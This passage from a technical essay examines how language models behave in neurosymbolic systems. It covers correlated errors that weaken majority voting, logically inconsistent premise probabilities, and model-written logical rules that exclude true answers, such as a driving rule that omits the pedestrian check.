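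Labelling a few concepts may take less effort than any of these changes. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to choose between the readings that the answers leave open. For the digit pairs, a single labelled image would rule out the swap, and an independent model's certainty would then be justified. Labels cannot help with a lamp hidden by glare, because the network can already recognise red and green, and the image does not show which one is lit.

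## Language models as voters, as sources of premises and as authors of rules

The neurosymbolic predictors in the driving and digit experiments combine a network trained for one task with hand-written rules. General-purpose language models can now supply both parts, and developers also let several of them vote on an answer. Voting models may make the same mistakes, a model may assign contradictory probabilities to premises, and a model may write a rule that excludes the true answer.

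### Different models, the same wrong answer

A majority vote is a rule whose conclusion is the answer most models give. Its appeal comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if voters are right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes more accurate with every pair of voters added. If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

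Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models err independently. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They ignored right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

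Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also shared wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did. Replacing weak voters with strong ones therefore makes each vote more accurate but makes the voters more likely to share wrong answers.

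Models that make the same mistake can outvote the models that are right. Suppose 15 models answer a question with four options, and six are right. The right answer wins by 6 to 3 if the other nine split evenly over the three wrong options, but loses by 8 to 6 if eight of them choose the same wrong option.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found this pattern when they gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had erred independently, each with the average accuracy of 74.6%, more than half would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

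In Manrique and colleagues' study, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points more accurate than the average model. It is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has no labelled questions to compare the models with. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for a developer who already knows which model is best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of four-option questions.

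Some of the shared errors have visible causes that adding a sixteenth model would not fix. Two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Models also tended to choose a concrete answer over options such as "none of the above".

### How many votes a panel is worth

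Statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. Suppose n models are each right with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the share of right votes is then

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances. For independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p) / n, so the correlated panel is as noisy as a smaller independent panel with

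effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand models count as fewer than two.

The middle column uses the error correlation that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The label that most of 100 human annotators chose counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about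 94%. On two similar datasets the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

False confidence is greatest when the panel is unanimous. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. A system that assumes independence and acts without further checks when all nine agree would expect one error in 10,000 such cases and get one in 11. Weighting the models by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical confusions, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

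Part of the shared error may come from the task, because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs and a model can give a defensible answer that counts as wrong. Kohli controlled for this by comparing pairs on which people disagreed about equally often, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns the effective number of votes, N, into an approximate accuracy for the majority:

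P(majority is right) ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / N)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kohli's nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5%. With N = 2.18 the formula gives 71%, close to the 72.0% that Kohli measured. The approximation is rough for so few votes, though, since it gives 65% for a single model that is right 67.5% of the time.

The effective number of voters has three limits. First, it must be calculated from the correlation between the models' errors, not between their answers. Two perfect detectors always give the same answer, so a correlation of answers would count them as one voter. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports 1.6 effective evaluations from five models, but appears to calculate this from how much their responses vary, which would also treat agreement on right answers as redundancy.

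An average can also hide where the models fail together. Nine models could make nearly independent errors on most questions but the same errors on questions about recent court rulings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes model judges that fail together everywhere from those that do so only on a vulnerable subgroup of cases, and builds a filter that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors.

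Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more fail together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) makes this point about a panel of three models that predict stock movements. It shows that, under an added assumption about how the errors are distributed, a higher correlation always lowers the majority's accuracy. The measured correlation was 0.96, so the panel had 1.03 effective votes. Its majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone, while independence predicts 64.9%.

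### Choosing models whose errors differ

If the errors were independent, the best panel of five would simply be the five most accurate models, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove. For correlated errors, they use a Gaussian copula, a way of linking separate error rates through hidden bell-shaped variables. Model j gets a hidden score

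Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ,

where U is shared by all the models and ξⱼ belongs to model j alone. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which Turkmen and colleagues set so that the model's overall error rate comes out right. U can stand for how easy the question is, so a low U makes all the models likely to fail. In the full method each pair of models has its own ρ, fitted to how often the two err on the same question.

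With a single ρ and equal accuracy α for all models, adding more of them never brings the error rate below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

For models that are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.55, the average ρ for the paper's medical questions, this floor is about 13%. Here ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation between their errors. For two such models, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33, so it would be wrong to put 0.55 into the formula for effective votes.

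The method selects a panel in four steps:

1. Run all the candidate models on questions with known answers.
2. Start with the model whose answers carry the most information about the truth.
3. Add the model whose answers tell the most beyond what the chosen models' answers already tell, and repeat until the panel has the desired size.
4. For each possible pattern of answers, such as "yes, yes, no, yes, no", look up which answer was more often correct in the labelled data, and return it.

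If the models' error rates do not depend on whether the true answer is yes or no, the gain in step 3 is the information the new model's answers give about the true answer, minus their overlap with the chosen models' answers, plus the overlap between the errors. The last term is added, even though shared errors seem harmful, because the method would otherwise penalise agreement too heavily. For an exact copy of a model that errs 20% of the time, the gain in bits is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, so the copy correctly adds nothing. Without the last term, the gain would be −0.72, which is impossible because a panel can always ignore an answer.

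Turkmen and colleagues tested a method for choosing a panel of models on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. The five most accurate models included four from OpenAI, whose hidden scores had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. Together these five had an error rate of 17.0%. The method instead picked two OpenAI models and one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The error rate fell to 16.3%, even though one of the five was right only 72.9% of the time. The most accurate single model had an error rate of 16.9% in the one run for which the paper lists the models. The five most accurate models together therefore did no better than that model alone, while the more varied panel did about half a point better.

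Combining models helps here, but only slightly, and the combining rule needs thousands of labelled answers. A plain majority vote would give the weakest of the five models the same weight as the strongest. Larger panels did worse. On a second set of questions, the error rate was 14.1% with six models and 17.1% with all 13, compared with 15.0% for the best single model in one run. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 labelled examples to learn what each pattern means.

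### Probabilities that contradict each other

A language model can also supply premises with probabilities attached, which a logic program then combines. These probabilities must be logically consistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, for example. If every dog is a mammal, "it is a mammal" must be at least as probable as "it is a dog".

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, checked this for 12 base models, which are trained only to predict the next word of a text. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers turned facts from a dictionary database and a knowledge graph into sentences such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and recorded the probability each model assigned to the last word.

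These raw probabilities do not measure how likely a statement is to be true. After "A golden retriever is a", both "dog" and "mammal" are correct, but the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to 1. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible. If there are 50, a word with a probability of 0.01 gets odds of about 0.5, which is a probability of 0.34. They call this step calibration, but it uses no labels and does not make the probabilities match how often the words are correct.

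In the table, the premise is the specific statement ("dog") and the conclusion is the general one ("mammal"). A negation pair passes if the statement and its negation have probabilities on opposite sides of 0.5.

| Model | Average probability of premise | Average probability of conclusion | Conclusion more probable than premise | Negation pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.53 | 0.70 | 65% | 19% |
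| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.70 | 0.45 | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.66 | 45% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 67% | 17% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.62 | 47% | 21% |

The larger models broke the first requirement more often. For *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave "flea" a probability of 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The model has presumably learned that fleas are insects, but a writer who has just named the species is more likely to continue with "flea", and the larger model predicts that better. An earlier study, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), found that larger models did better at basic probabilistic reasoning, although they still failed often.

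Richardson and colleagues also tested conclusions that need two premises, such as "a golden retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal". The conclusion was more probable than the product of its premises in 42% of cases with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 83% with the smallest Gemma model. A conclusion less probable than the product does not always contradict its premises, because the lower Fréchet bound is below the product. For two premises at 0.7, the bound is 0.4 and the product is 0.49.

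Some results also depend on the rescaling. A model should not assign high probability to two statements that place the same city in different countries. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model passed this test in 24%, 44% or 59% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted plausible continuations. Its pass rate for negations was between 17% and 19% with all three methods.

Asking a model a direct question gives more consistent numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For every label, they asked whether it applies and, separately, whether it does not, which makes 480 pairs of questions. They asked both Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first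 word of its answer and from a number it stated.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the two probabilities from a sum of 1 | Both on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 7% |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 12% |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 42% |

Based on the first word of each answer, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev erred slightly in the opposite direction, and the probabilities it gave to the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Its developer says that answers to separate questions need not be consistent.

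Such a gap makes a rule's conclusion depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a rule needs "the claim is supported" and one other premise with a probability of 0.9. One programmer asks the model whether the claim is supported, and another asks whether it is not supported and subtracts the resulting probability from 1. With Qwen's first-word probabilities, the two programs would differ on average by 0.29 in the premise's probability and by 0.26 in the conclusion's, although they encode the same logic.

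Consistency checks need no labels, so they are an easy way to find faults, but passing them is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) shows that a model's probabilities can obey every logical identity and still be unrelated to the truth. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to every false claim and 0.1 to its negation is consistent. Probabilities can also match frequencies on average and still contradict each other on every input.

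### From a language model's scores to a logic program

OrLog, a search system, passes a language model's probabilities to exactly the kind of program that depends on them. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, built it for queries such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". It works as follows:

1. A search engine finds 20 candidates.
2. A language model splits the query into simple statements and a logical formula.
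3. A language model reads each statement about each candidate, and OrLog turns the scores for the words "True" and "False" into a probability.
4. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, computes the probability that the candidate satisfies the formula.
5. OrLog ranks the candidates by that probability.

For the museum query, the result is

P(museum) × (1 − (1 − P(Paris)) × (1 − P(Amsterdam))) × (1 − P(art museum)).

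The middle factor is a noisy-or, which is wrong here because a museum in Paris is usually not also in Amsterdam. If the model splits its probability evenly between the two cities, the factor is 0.75 instead of 1, the same error as with the undecided digit pairs. The museum then ranks below another that is certainly in Paris, even though both satisfy this part of the query.

Hoveyda and colleagues tested OrLog on 1,727 queries about Wikipedia entries. When the model could read a description of each candidate, OrLog put right answers at the top more often than a language model that reasoned through the whole query in text, especially for queries with "or", and it used about 90% fewer tokens. Like the mean reciprocal rank for knowledge graphs, their measures do not test whether the probabilities are calibrated. Hoveyda and colleagues call the inputs plausibility scores rather than strict probabilities.

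Two other methods address parts of that question. *Double-Calibration* (2026) estimates a confidence for each piece of evidence from a knowledge graph and gives it to a language model, aiming to calibrate the evidence and the final answer together. That model makes the final judgement, so the method does not test what a logical formula does to the errors. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) is closer to weighted model counting. It uses an entailment model to score how well the conclusion follows from each possible combination of premises, then averages the scores, weighted by the combinations' probabilities.

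Suppose two premises are independent and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The entailment model gives the conclusion a probability of 0.9 if both hold, 0.3 if only the first does, 0.1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.59. A strict rule that needs both premises would return 0.56. The average allows for partial support, but it also depends on the entailment scores, which may be miscalibrated too.

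### Rules that exclude the true answer

Language models can also write the rules by translating them from a text. *CPUNeSy* (2026) observes that systems of this kind accept the solver's result without checking whether the source text supports the formal problem the model wrote.

A wrong rule does particular damage in predictors that enforce their rules strictly. One common design, the semantic probabilistic layer, removes the answers that the rule forbids and rescales the rest, as semantic conditioning does. Suppose the intended rule is "if the light is green and the road is clear, drive on", and a language model leaves out the clear road and writes "if the light is green, drive on". The camera shows a green light and a pedestrian on the road, and the network reads the scene well:

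| Complete answer | Network | With the intended rule | With the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, road not clear, wait (true) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Green, road clear, drive on | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Green, road not clear, drive on | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Not green, road not clear, wait | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The probability of driving on rises from 0.09 to 0.90. Calibrating the network cannot fix this. Even if the network gave the true answer a probability of 0.999999, the layer would remove that answer and divide the remaining millionth among the wrong answers.

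In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes. For each of 18 tasks, ranging from digit sums and sudoku to the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, they gave open-weight models a description and a list of variables and asked for a logical formula. They scored each formula by comparing the answers it permits with those that an expert's formula permits. The critical measure is recall, the share of valid answers that the model's formula keeps, because the predictor can never return an answer that the formula excludes.

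The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average recall of 84%, and 8% of its formulas contained syntax errors. The weakest, gemma3-27b, had a recall of 16%, and 56% of its formulas contained syntax errors. Detailed task descriptions raised the average recall over all models from 46% to 53%. Letting the models write Python code for a constraint library, instead of the bare format that logic solvers read, raised recall from 47% to 62%.

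Bortolotti and colleagues then trained predictors with formulas from three of the models, each with the prompt and format that had worked best. Of the 54 combinations of model and task, 13 produced no usable predictor, all with the two smaller models. Of the other 41 formulas, 37 permitted exactly the same answers as the expert's. The resulting predictors had F1 scores less than 0.03 lower on average than those with expert rules. Some of that difference is probably noise from training or from how the formula was compiled, because on several tasks a formula equivalent to the expert's still lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.09.

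Three formulas permitted some wrong answers and one was far too strict. For a route-planning task, two models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many answers as the expert's, and the F1 score dropped by at most 0.03. A network can learn from its training data to give the extra answers a low probability. In a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the smallest model wrote a formula that kept only 2% of the valid answers. The F1 score fell only from 0.81 to 0.70, perhaps because most test images had answers among those that remained.

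An overly strict rule is most dangerous when the answers it excludes are rare. If an excluded answer occurs in the training data, the loss for that example is −log 0, which is infinite, so the developer should notice unless the software caps the loss. If the answer first occurs after deployment, the developer gets no such warning.

Before that happens, developers can test the formula on correctly labelled answers. If 300 such answers all satisfy it, they can be 95% confident that it excludes fewer than 1% of true answers from the same source. While the system runs, they can monitor the total probability that the network assigns to permitted answers. In the driving example this total is 0.10, a sign that the network and the rule conflict, but rescaling hides it. Developers can also allow a small chance that the rule is wrong, as in Shafer's discounting of the two doctors. With a 2% chance,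 the predictor would give the true answer a probability of 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 instead of 0. That is still far too low to make the car wait, but later evidence could raise it.

Training with the semantic loss instead avoids the exact zero, but then a correct rule no longer guarantees anything.
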